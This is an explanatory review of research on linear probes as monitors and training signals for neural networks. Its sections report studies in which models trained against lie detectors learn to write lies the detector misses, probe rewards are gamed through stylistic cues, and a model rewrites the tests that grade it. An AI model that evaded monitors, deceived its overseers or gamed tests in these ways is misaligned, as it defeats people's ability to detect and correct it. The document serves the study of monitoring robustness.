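The lower figure for shared features comes from removing 16 of them and the higher one from removing 54. The model always gave a valid answer, so the flips don't come from a general breakdown. The held-out column is the fairest comparison, because the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested their removal on the other. The order is the same there, but the gap between shared and probe-only features is much smaller than in the headline figures.

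Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model uses it to some extent. Removing sixteen features, chosen for both how closely they align with the probe and how strongly they fire, flipped almost as many. Alignment with the probe alone is therefore a poor guide to which features the model uses, but the probe still helps to find them.

The flips did not make the model honest. Across 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues' explanation is that the shared features supply evidence for answering "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whatever the facts are. The direction in this experiment controlled which word the model chose, so finding that a truth direction controls a model's answers does not show that an engineer can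 use it to enforce honesty.

### Parasite features

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted output and still mislead us about how the network works. Suppose a language model has an activation g that is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and an activation p that is negative if the subject is singular and positive if it is plural. Later layers choose "is" when p is negative and "are" when it is positive, and ignore g. "The man next to the counter" gives (g, p) = (−1, −0.5) and "the woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so the model correctly continues both with "is".

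The direction halfway between g and p seems to confirm the false claim that the model uses "are" for women. Copying the woman's reading along this direction into the man's sentence adds 1 to both activations, giving (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". Copying the man's reading into the woman's sentence subtracts 1 from both, giving (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". Gender has no influence on the verb in normal operation, but both swaps give the predicted verb because they read gender from one activation and write the result into another.

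*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave this kind of direction its name. It proves that an interpretability method can find such a direction whenever one direction cleanly separates two groups of inputs, another controls the output, and the readings within each group are close enough together. The main theorem allows the method to stretch and skew the activation space. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers pure rotations, which DAS normally uses.

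The man-and-woman claim is easy to reject, because the unmodified model never writes "are" for a single woman. The danger is greater when the claim is plausible. Other researchers had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with an internal "carry the one" variable. The usual version of DAS couldn't find it, but with a slightly more flexible version, Sutter and colleagues found a direction that passed the test. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. Copying the carry reading from the second sum into the first changes the answer from 91 to 81, as the theory predicts.

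Then they removed the two-dimensional subspace the method had found. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it could add almost perfectly without the supposed carry variable. This isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

In a more damaging check, Sutter and colleagues trained the same method to make the carry reading change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Nobody thinks the model adds 7 when it carries a one, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model has a carry variable. Like random word labels for probes, this check shows how much an intervention method can achieve when there is nothing to find.

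They also describe how to recognise a parasite by mapping the outputs around the original activations. If a feature for singular and plural subjects is genuine, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region where the model writes plural verbs. If it is a parasite, both groups of inputs start in the region where the intervention changes nothing, and only the swap moves one group out. For instance, the man's and woman's sentences both start where p is negative.

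The birth-year result is less exposed to this problem. Emneby and colleagues fitted their penalised probe without any interventions, and swaps along the probe still changed the model's answers. Only the choice among about a dozen values of λ depended on the swaps.

### Which requirements need causal evidence?

A monitor often doesn't need causal evidence. If a probe detects a request for help with a weapon, software outside the model can block the reply whether or not the model itself uses the direction the probe reads. The monitor does need the correlation between the probe's reading and such requests to remain stable on the inputs it will receive. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two families of language models, the parts of the network that encode a concept and the parts that generate the output don't overlap causally. A probe that reads such an encoding could work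 well in a monitor but not help explain the model's reply.

A monitor can still be harder to evade if the model uses the direction the monitor reads. When the model needs that direction to produce harmful instructions, an attacker who suppresses the reading also makes the instructions worse. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to change the reading without affecting the instructions.

For a behaviour requirement such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign", an engineer can count violations on test images without knowing whether the network uses either reading. This matters for a proof over a region of embeddings, because the verifier can vary the activations in ways that photographs never do. In the case with 10,000 examples, suppose the region lets the unused component move by 0.1, which is 100 times its usual spread. The probe gives that component a weight of 10, so its reading changes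 by 1, twice the typical contribution of the component that the network uses, while the network's output stays the same. The verifier could then report a counterexample caused by how the engineer fitted the probe. Some of the counterexamples that Mangal and colleagues found may have this cause, since they also fitted their affine map by regression. Adding a penalty to the regression is an easy precaution before any such proof.

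A classifier can satisfy "truck implies wheels more than ears" while relying entirely on the road, so a requirement about why it gives an answer needs causal evidence. To know that the classifier recognises trucks by their wheels, an engineer has to remove or swap what the wheels probe reads and show that this changes the truck score, while changes of the same size in random directions do not.

| Purpose | What has to be true | Evidence |
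|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | The reading stays correlated with the concept on new inputs | Labelled examples from actual use |
| Checking behaviour on test inputs | The probe detects the concept | Concept alignment and a count of violations |
| Proving behaviour over a region | The same, and the reading doesn't depend on directions that barely vary in real inputs | A penalised probe, and a check on whether real inputs come near any counterexample |
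| Showing the reason for an output | The output depends on the reading | Removal and swaps with random controls, and a check for parasites |
| Correcting the model by steering | The direction moves the output the intended way | Steering trials, with side effects measured |

Average results aren't enough for a requirement that must hold for every input. Removing the truth direction left 82% of Gemma's answers unchanged. In some of these cases the direction may have had no influence, and in others it may have shifted the score without reversing the answer. Measuring the change in score on each input is therefore more informative than counting how many answers changed.

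With a simple enough network, an engineer could write this change into the requirement itself, as in "if the network outputs truck, removing the wheels direction must lower the truck score by at least 0.5". When a single linear layer turns the embedding into class scores, as in ResNet18, removing direction d lowers the truck score by

(t · d) × ((h − μ) · d)

where t is the list of weights for truck. The first factor is a fixed number and the second is linear in the embedding, so a verifier could check the condition as one more inequality. It would cover only the last layer's use of wheels, and the 0.5 would be the engineer's choice. But a classifier whose last layer ignored the wheels direction would fail the requirement, because t · d would be zero.

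## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its probes?

An engineer whose network fails a requirement can keep training the network until it passes. Suppose the requirement is that a chatbot's activations must not register a false claim while it writes an answer. The engineer penalises every answer that gets a high score from the "is a false claim" probe, and after some training the scores fall. The chatbot may now make fewer false claims, or it may make just as many while its activations no longer register them in a form the probe detects. The requirement counts as satisfied in both cases.

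### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. It applies to probes because even an accurate probe usually responds to more than its concept. Suppose the false-claim probe's score is 0.6 × false + 0.4 × confident, because most false claims in its training examples came in confident sentences. A confident false claim scores 1. Correcting the claim lowers the score to 0.4, and hedging it with "possibly" lowers the score to 0.6 without making the claim any truer. If the threshold is 0.7, either change satisfies the requirement.

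This probe may have been accurate before training, when confidence and falsehood were correlated. Training can break that correlation because it reinforces any change that lowers the probe's score, and a chatbot may learn to hedge more easily than it learns to get facts right.

Developers know the problem from reward models, networks that predict which answers people will prefer. They train a chatbot to score highly with the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the score can keep rising while people's preference for the chatbot's answers levels off or falls. The same can happen without training, when software picks the highest-scoring of many answers.

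Training can also satisfy a probe without changing the chatbot's text, because a probe scores activations, and training can change the activations that go with a given text. The same false sentence might score 3 before training and −1 afterwards. A reward model doesn't have this weakness. It scores the text itself, so training can raise its score only by changing the text.

### Four routes from a probe to the weights

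Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write these two effects as separate terms. If the penalty for an answer y is its probe score s(y), the gradient of the average penalty is the average of

s(y) × ∇log π(y) + ∇s(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction. The term with π makes high-scoring answers less likely, so it changes what the model writes. The term ∇s(y) lowers an answer's score without changing its wording, so it changes how the model represents that answer.

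If the engineer sends gradients through the probe, both terms act on the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict example texts, the wording is fixed and only ∇s(y) remains. The penalty then acts directly only on the activations, so any improvement in what the model later writes is a side effect.

The engineer can instead treat the score as a plain number and use it as a reward. The model writes an answer, the probe scores the model's activations, and training makes the answer more or less likely based on that score. This removes ∇s(y), so updates don't directly optimize the score of a given answer. But the activations still shift as the weights change. If a shift happens to make the probe miss some false answers, those answers get more reward and become more common.

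The software passes each answer through a frozen copy of the starting model and applies the probe there. The score then depends only on the text, so changes in the trained model's activations can't affect it. But hedged false claims would still score better than confident ones.

Developers can also use the probe only before training, to score a fixed set of answers and mark the better one in each pair. The model then learns from these pairs. The probe's mistakes still enter the training data, but the model can't try new wordings and learn which ones score well.

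Fel and colleagues compared three of these routes on a language model that could cheat on its training task. Training with gradients through the score lowered the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases with and without the concept) from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing. Using the score as a plain reward, read from either the trained model or a frozen copy, kept it between 0.87 and 0.90. Newly fitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in these runs. Cheating fell even in the run where the original probe ended up close to guessing.

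### Toxic replies from a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared training a model on answers preferred by probes with training it on gradients passed through probes. Their model, Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A probe marked the least toxic reply as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones. In a comparison run, a classifier that reads only text chose the pairs instead of the probe.

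In the gradient runs, the model was fine-tuned on toxic comments, with the probe's confidence added to the training loss. The held-out probes in the table were not used in training, and the retrained probes are new ones fitted to the model's activations after training.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
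| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, gradients through one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, gradients through ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before preference training, 23% of replies were toxic. All three preference runs lowered that figure, and the probes that chose the pairs remained accurate. Probes performed worst after the run that used a text classifier and no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices helps preserve the features that the probe uses.

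A more mundane possible explanation is that the same text classifier was used to choose the pairs and to label toxic replies in the evaluation. Training on those pairs may have removed the replies that the classifier scored as clearly toxic and left mostly borderline ones, which would be hard for any probe to classify.

The differences are also small, given that they come from single runs. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by three replies. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining recovers a probe's accuracy, but in all three preference runs the retrained probes did slightly worse than the held-out ones. Retraining may have used too few toxic replies, since 500 replies contain only about 55 if 11% are toxic.

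In the gradient runs, the penalty barely changed behaviour. Fine-tuning raised toxicity from 22% to 38%, and the penalty lowered that to 35%. In a separate trial, multiplying the penalty by 1,000 still left toxicity at 34 to 39%, compared with 40% without the penalty. In the single-probe run, the probe's final AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the run without a penalty, while retrained probes reached 0.973. That is the pattern to expect if the activations moved slightly away from the probe's direction.

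Wehner and Fritz also suspect that training lowered the scores of all replies without changing their order. Such a shift doesn't change the AUC. Suppose toxic replies score 2 and 3, harmless ones score −2 and −1, and the threshold is 0. If training subtracts 4 from every score, no reply exceeds the threshold and the requirement holds, although the AUC is still 1 and the replies are as toxic as before. An engineer who relies on a threshold therefore has to check it again on labelled replies after training.

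### Fewer hallucinations with a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT to train the model to hallucinate less, that is, to present fewer false statements as fact. One pair of probes finds factual claims in a long answer and flags those that are probably false. For each flagged claim, the model writes a short passage that maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, read the frozen copy's activations on that passage and supply the reward. This paper and the one by Fel and colleagues both come from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

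The researchers multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so that a passage with a high probe score would earn little if it was unreadable or irrelevant. The starting model gave these ratings after reading the text.

Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose the best. Of those 58 points:

- 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
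- 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 came from the corrections themselves.

Most of the headline figure therefore depends on the monitor and the inserted corrections, which produced a fall of roughly 31% even with the untrained model. The 10 points are the best measure of how training changed the model's ordinary answers.

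Those 10 points don't seem to come from making fewer claims. The model's answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims after training, compared with 63.6 before. In 1,000 blind comparisons, another model, Gemini, picked the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality hardly changed.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still ranked answers well on the trained model. They chose among 32 corrections twice, once with the probes reading the frozen copy and once with them reading the trained model. The chosen corrections succeeded about equally often. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked answers well after training, though it comes from one training run and doesn't test a fixed threshold.

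The reward did not use the probes that flag false claims. On the trained model, at a fixed threshold, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, but they flagged only 56% of the false claims. Even after the 58% fall, there are therefore many remaining hallucinations that the probes never flagged for correction.

The researchers' explanation is that the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe. They accept that this could change with more training. The method is also cheap. They estimate that the probe rewards cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, while having Gemini check the same answers with web searches would have cost about $344,000.

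### When a lie detector produces honesty

A frozen copy doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a case that rewards undetected lies more than the truth. Each of their 65,000 examples contains some facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. Simulated labellers value a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. The detector is a linear probe on the starting model's activations, and the researchers used it only to label the answers.

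They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those labels with two methods, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DPO uses the fixed pairs. In GRPO, the model writes several new answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores come from a reward model trained to predict the labels, so it can miss what the detector misses.

| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Lies among the trained model's answers |
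|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of them. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

If the detector catches 70% of lies, a randomly chosen lie earns an average reward of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, compared with 1 for telling the truth, so lying indiscriminately would lower a model's reward. The GRPO models gained because they learned, through trial and error, to write the particular lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, so changes inside the trained model can't explain the result.

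How far a model may move from its starting point matters too. Many training methods subtract β times a measure of that distance, the KL divergence, from the reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the best possible model under such a penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y, and r(y) is the reward. Suppose the starting model writes one undetected lie for every 1,000 truthful answers, and the lie's reward is 1 higher than a truthful answer's. With β at 0.2, the formula multiplies the ratio of lies to truths by e⁵, or about 148, giving roughly one lie for every seven truths. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, giving about 22 lies for every truth.

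Real training may not reach this optimum, but Cundy and Gleave saw the same tendency. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, around 90% of answers were undetected lies at β below 0.05, and the share of lies approached zero as β rose. When the detector caught 91%, β mattered much less. They recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training on fixed pairs instead of by trial and error, strongly penalizing movement away from an honest starting model, and keeping a separate monitor that training never uses.

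The exact tipping point probably won't carry over to other cases, since the study used one dataset, simulated labellers and models of at most 8 billion parameters. But the direction of the result is clear, and other experiments have also found that models can learn to evade activation monitors when training rewards it. In the run with 93% lies, many of the lies still scored well above truthful answers while staying under the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

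### A probe for correct sums

In their Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied a task where a simple program can check every answer. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A linear probe separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe only to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

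They then used the probe's confidence as the only reward.

| Training step | Average probe confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Nothing looked wrong for about 30 steps, but then confidence approached certainty while accuracy fell to 25 points below its starting value. In the model's earlier answers, phrases such as "step by step" had correlated with correct sums, and the probe had apparently learned to respond to that style. In a second run, started from an earlier version of the model, every answer eventually had at least three of seven such stylistic features, and the correlation between style and correctness dropped from 0.32 to 0.03.

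The reward came from a copy of the model that the researchers replaced with the latest version each round. The experiment therefore didn't test a frozen copy, and some of the damage may come from changes in the activations. It also covered only one task and one tiny model, and the researchers didn't repeat it on the larger model they used elsewhere. However, they could use the checker to tell with certainty which answers were right.

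Accuracy didn't collapse when the probe's confidence was multiplied by the checker's score, which is at most 0.1 for a wrong answer. It also didn't collapse when the checker determined the reward and the probe only selected which answers the model learned from. But both safeguards need a checker, and people use probes mainly when they don't have one.

A probe reward may have worked for hallucinations and failed here partly because the honest way to earn it was easier to learn for hallucinations. A model can easily learn to retract a claim it is unsure of. A model with half a billion parameters can't easily learn to solve harder sums, and copying a style is much simpler. Prasad and colleagues also used a larger model, a truly frozen copy and a check on legibility, so the two studies can't show which difference mattered.

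Cheating on coding tasks resembles the hallucination case because the model can usually write honest code instead. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model learned to rewrite the tests that graded it. The researchers suppressed this cheating by using a concept score from the model's activations to reduce the credit such answers received during training.

### Training a network to stop using a concept

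Fel and colleagues also trained networks on requirements about what the output depends on. They trained an image classifier on 2,066 images of birds, with every land bird on a land background and every water bird on a water background, so the network could predict every training label from the background alone. After ordinary training, accuracy was only 51.6% on the worst combination of bird type and background.

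The researchers then penalised the classifier for depending on the background direction, which they had found using 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. In the fully trainable network, penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%.

Penalties that led to similar accuracy had different effects on the probe. With a linear last layer, removing a direction d lowers a class score by (t · d) × ((h − μ) · d), as in the truck example. Training can make this product zero either through t · d, so that the last layer ignores the background, or through (h − μ) · d, so that the embedding no longer contains the background along d. Fel and colleagues found that a penalty on the slope alone, which corresponds to t · d, left the background probe almost perfect, while a penalty on a product of this kind tended to erase the background from the embedding.

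Either result satisfies the requirement that the class must not depend on the background, but an engineer who also wants to monitor the background needs the penalty on the slope. The same choice arises with a chatbot that should recognise harmful requests, since training that erases "harmful" from its activations would also remove its basis for refusing them.

When the researchers kept penalising the original direction, the network began to encode the background along a different one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. Some older methods erase a concept instead of penalising its use. After these were applied, no linear probe could detect the background at that layer, but the information was still there. A new linear probe had an AUC of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe had over 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

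Fel and colleagues therefore recommend stating which kind of monitor still works after training.

| Simplest monitor that still detects the concept | Likely state of the concept |
|---|---|
| The original probe | Still readable along its old direction |
| A newly fitted linear probe | Moved to another direction |
| A nonlinear probe at the same layer | Present, but no weighted sum picks it out |
| A probe at another layer | Hard or impossible to read at the original layer |
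| A separate model that reads the text | Visible in the text, perhaps not in the activations |

A concept-level requirement needs either the original probe to keep working after training or a new concept map. In most of the experiments, a new linear probe was enough. For example, OLMo-3-7B was trained not to let sycophancy affect which answers it preferred. The original direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted probe's AUC stayed perfect.

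### Should anyone train on these signals?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argued that nobody should train a model to satisfy its probes. If a model produces an output X by some method M, and people analyse M with a technique T, his rule is "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." People need T to detect when a model misbehaves. He wrote that training on T teaches the model to defeat it, so people can no longer tell what the model is doing when they most need to. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2022.

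The rule forbids all four routes, including a probe that only chooses between finished answers. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, objects that every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations. Activations may also make some requirements easier to state, such as that a model should not behave well only because it recognises a test. He expects training to take the easiest path, so fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning the intended behaviour. This is much easier to achieve than making a probe that is impossible to fool.

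Critics commenting on Nanda's essay replied that the order of the checks matters. Someone who trains on behaviour can still look for hidden problems in the model's written reasoning, and then in its activations. After training on the activations, there is no deeper level left to inspect. The critics also fear that companies will adopt any method that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it hides problems. Nanda answers that "activations" covers many techniques, and that one may still work when another fails. He adds that interpretability isn't yet reliable enough to be the final test, since there is no lie detector he trusts.

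Nanda worries that refitting a probe repeatedly during training could push a model towards activations that no probe can read. The evidence is mixed. Frequent updates helped in the bird experiment. But when Fel and colleagues trained a language model to be less harmful, using a fixed direction on a frozen copy of the model led to less harmful answers than continually updating the probes, with no difference in usefulness. It also left the concept easier to monitor.

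In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire concedes that simply sending gradients through a probe makes the probe fail. It proposes using a frozen copy, avoiding working against what the model learns from the data, and training with one set of interpretability tools while testing with another. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this approach because it is developing a platform for training models. Much of the favourable evidence comes from its own researchers, so independent replications would be stronger evidence than further results from the company.

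In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) agrees with Mowshowitz about today's language models but defends a different design based on the human brain. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so a belief can trigger a reward. In his account, that reward changes what people want, not directly what they believe, so it doesn't push the belief into a form the reward system fails to recognise. A language model has no such separation, because the same weights serve both purposes.

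Byrnes soon added the correction that if a deceptive plan happens not to trigger the alarm, the reward will still make it more common. A frozen copy has the same limitation, because the reader stays fixed but any text it misclassifies is still rewarded. Cundy and Gleave's results show how serious this can be.

*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), a review by a researcher at the research group Aether, argues that developers may train on internal signals if they keep other measures for validation, and if those measures don't fail in the same cases as the training signal. In one experiment it describes, a probe with only about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating on coding problems in every run, though a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

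The experiments support this position more than they support a complete ban. Training with gradients through a probe damaged the probe most, and trial and error against a weak detector produced the most lies. Choosing between finished answers did little harm in either of the two studies that tried it. None of these studies used a frontier model. Probes can also lose accuracy during ordinary training, so each study needs a comparison run that trains without the probe.

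It is hard to find a measure that fails in different cases from the training probes. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes were all trained on the same collection of comments, with labels from the same text classifier, so they are less independent than the average cosine of 0.25 between their directions suggests. If that classifier misses sarcastic insults, the training probes and the held-out probes can all miss them too, and only someone reading the replies would notice.

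## Does a requirement stay valid when the model is updated?

After release, developers often fine-tune a network on new data, compress it or replace it with a successor. A concept term, unlike a pixel range or a class name, doesn't mean the same thing for every version, because the engineer fitted its probe to the activations of one particular set of weights. If an update changes how the network encodes "octagonal", the old probe still returns a number, but it may measure something else.

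### The same outputs in different coordinates

This can happen even if every output stays the same. Suppose the last inner layer of a sign classifier has two activations, z₁ for how octagonal the object is and z₂ for how red it is. The network outputs "stop sign" when 2z₁ + z₂ is above 1.5, and the octagon probe detects an octagon when z₁ is above 0.5. An engineer then swaps the two neurons, so z₁ now represents redness and z₂ represents octagonal shape. To match, the engineer changes the next layer to compute z₁ + 2z₂.

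| Scene | Activations before | Activations after | Stop-sign score, before and after | Octagon reported before | Octagon reported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in daylight | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | yes | yes |
| Stop sign at dusk | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) | 2.2 | yes | no |
| Red van | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | no | yes |

The old octagon probe now measures redness, and the old red probe measures octagonal shape. The requirement "stop sign implies octagonal" held for all three scenes before the swap, but the stop sign at dusk now violates it. The requirement "red and octagonal implies stop sign" still gives the right result every time, because the order of "red" and "octagonal" doesn't matter. An engineer who rechecked only the second requirement wouldn't notice the problem.

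In the simplest case, an update replaces the embedding h with Gh, where G is any invertible matrix. The next layer can undo this change by applying G⁻¹ first, but a probe that used the direction v must now use (G⁻¹)ᵀv to give every input the same score as before.

### When does a translation exist?

Lee and Kondor prove a converse, that two networks with identical output scores must have last embeddings related in this way. Let h(x) and h′(x) be the two networks' embeddings of an input x, each with d activations, and let W and W′ be the weights of their final layers. The theorem has four conditions:

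- Both final layers are linear and have no offsets.
- The scores agree on every input compared, so Wh(x) = W′h′(x).
- The embeddings h(x) span the whole space, so no direction is missing from all of them.
- W and W′ both have rank d, so neither final layer ignores any direction.

Then exactly one invertible matrix G satisfies h′(x) = Gh(x) for every input x. We can find G by choosing d outputs whose rows in W are linearly independent. The same rows of W′ are then also independent, so the two sets of rows form invertible square matrices, W_d and W′_d. Since W′_d h′(x) = W_d h(x), G = (W′_d)⁻¹W_d. If the final layers have offsets, the map from h to h′ can also include a constant shift, which makes it affine.

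The rank condition excludes many image classifiers. The ResNet18 classifier that Mangal and colleagues verified has 512 activations but only ten outputs, so its final layer has a rank of at most 10. Two such classifiers could agree on every score and still encode wheels in unrelated ways. A language model can meet the condition because it scores tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand activations.

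Updates normally change the scores, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the two models' scores differ by a typical (root-mean-square) amount ε, some linear map matches their embeddings to within ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the second model's final layer stretches any vector. If that layer barely stretches vectors in some direction, σ is tiny and the theorem allows large differences along that direction. The theorem also covers only the last embedding, while safety probes often read earlier layers, so experiments are needed to determine whether a probe can move between real models.

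### Moving safety monitors from Qwen to Mistral

Changing an embedding perpendicular to a linear probe's direction doesn't affect the probe's output, so an engineer doesn't have to translate the whole embedding. For a set of probes, Lee and Kondor define the probe-visible part as what remains after removing every direction that affects none of the probes. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-7B, so the visible part has at most 11 dimensions, compared with 3,584 for the whole embedding.

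They then ran about 21,000 different unlabelled texts through Qwen-7B and a second model, and fitted a regression to predict the probe-visible part of Qwen's embedding from the second model's embedding. The old probes score that prediction, so the second model needs no labelled data. The table gives AUCs.

| Concept | Qwen-7B, original | Moved to Qwen-14B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to a network with random weights |
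|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Four of the five probes kept most of their accuracy on Mistral, a model from a different company. The translated toxicity probe slightly exceeded the 0.912 AUC of a new probe trained on 500 labelled examples from Mistral. But the jailbreaking probe became nearly useless, and the procedure would not have revealed this without labels.

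The unlabelled texts also have to be relevant to the concept each probe detects. When Lee and Kondor fitted the regression on film reviews alone, for a smaller Qwen model, the sentiment probe still had an AUC of 0.966, but the AUC fell to 0.596 for the toxicity probe and 0.523 for the jailbreaking probe. Film reviews rarely activate the directions that those two probes use, so the regression can't learn to translate them.

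Another kind of failure occurs when the set of probes doesn't cover a concept. Lee and Kondor removed the sentiment probe from the set, rebuilt the visible part from the other ten and tried to move the sentiment probe to Mistral. Almost none of its direction lay in the remaining visible part, and its AUC fell to 0.490. A regression on the whole embedding still moved it with an AUC of 0.972. Lee and Kondor prefer the first result because it shows that coverage is missing, and they call cases like the second silent failures. With all 11 probes in the set, 5 of 21 concepts were silent failures.

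It is odd to call a probe that works a "failure". Lee and Kondor reasonably worry that nobody could know it works without labels, but their own warning sign is unreliable too. When they removed the jailbreaking probe, only 17% of its direction (measured by squared length) lay in the remaining visible part, yet its AUC on Mistral rose from 0.669 to 0.922. A small labelled test set would show more directly whether a probe works.

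### How quickly do probes decay?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how routine updates affect probes when nobody is training against them. Duan trained linear probes for four concepts at six layers of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

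| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of probes | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

How much a probe's performance fell depended as much on the concept as on the update. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of personal-information probes, 36% of harmfulness probes and 8% of refusal probes. The drop in AUC understates the practical damage. The median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 of AUC, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

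In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) seems to find the opposite. Tsatsos trained a probe for unsafe requests on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The direction between the class means had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

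A 35-degree rotation reduces a probe's performance only modestly. If the two classes form equally round clouds, a probe at angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, or 82% at 35 degrees. For the Llama reasoning model, a new probe had an AUC of 0.930. From that value, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.89 for the old probe, which scored 0.897.

The two studies' results are probably consistent. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones with similarly alarming words, and Duan's most stable probes, those for refusal, used the same set. The survival of one concept after an update is therefore poor evidence that another will survive. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that probes fitted to base models can often predict what information the chat versions contain about a subject,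 even when those versions refuse to discuss it.

Thresholds fared worse than AUC. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. The same probes and threshold flagged 38 to 68% on the reasoning models.

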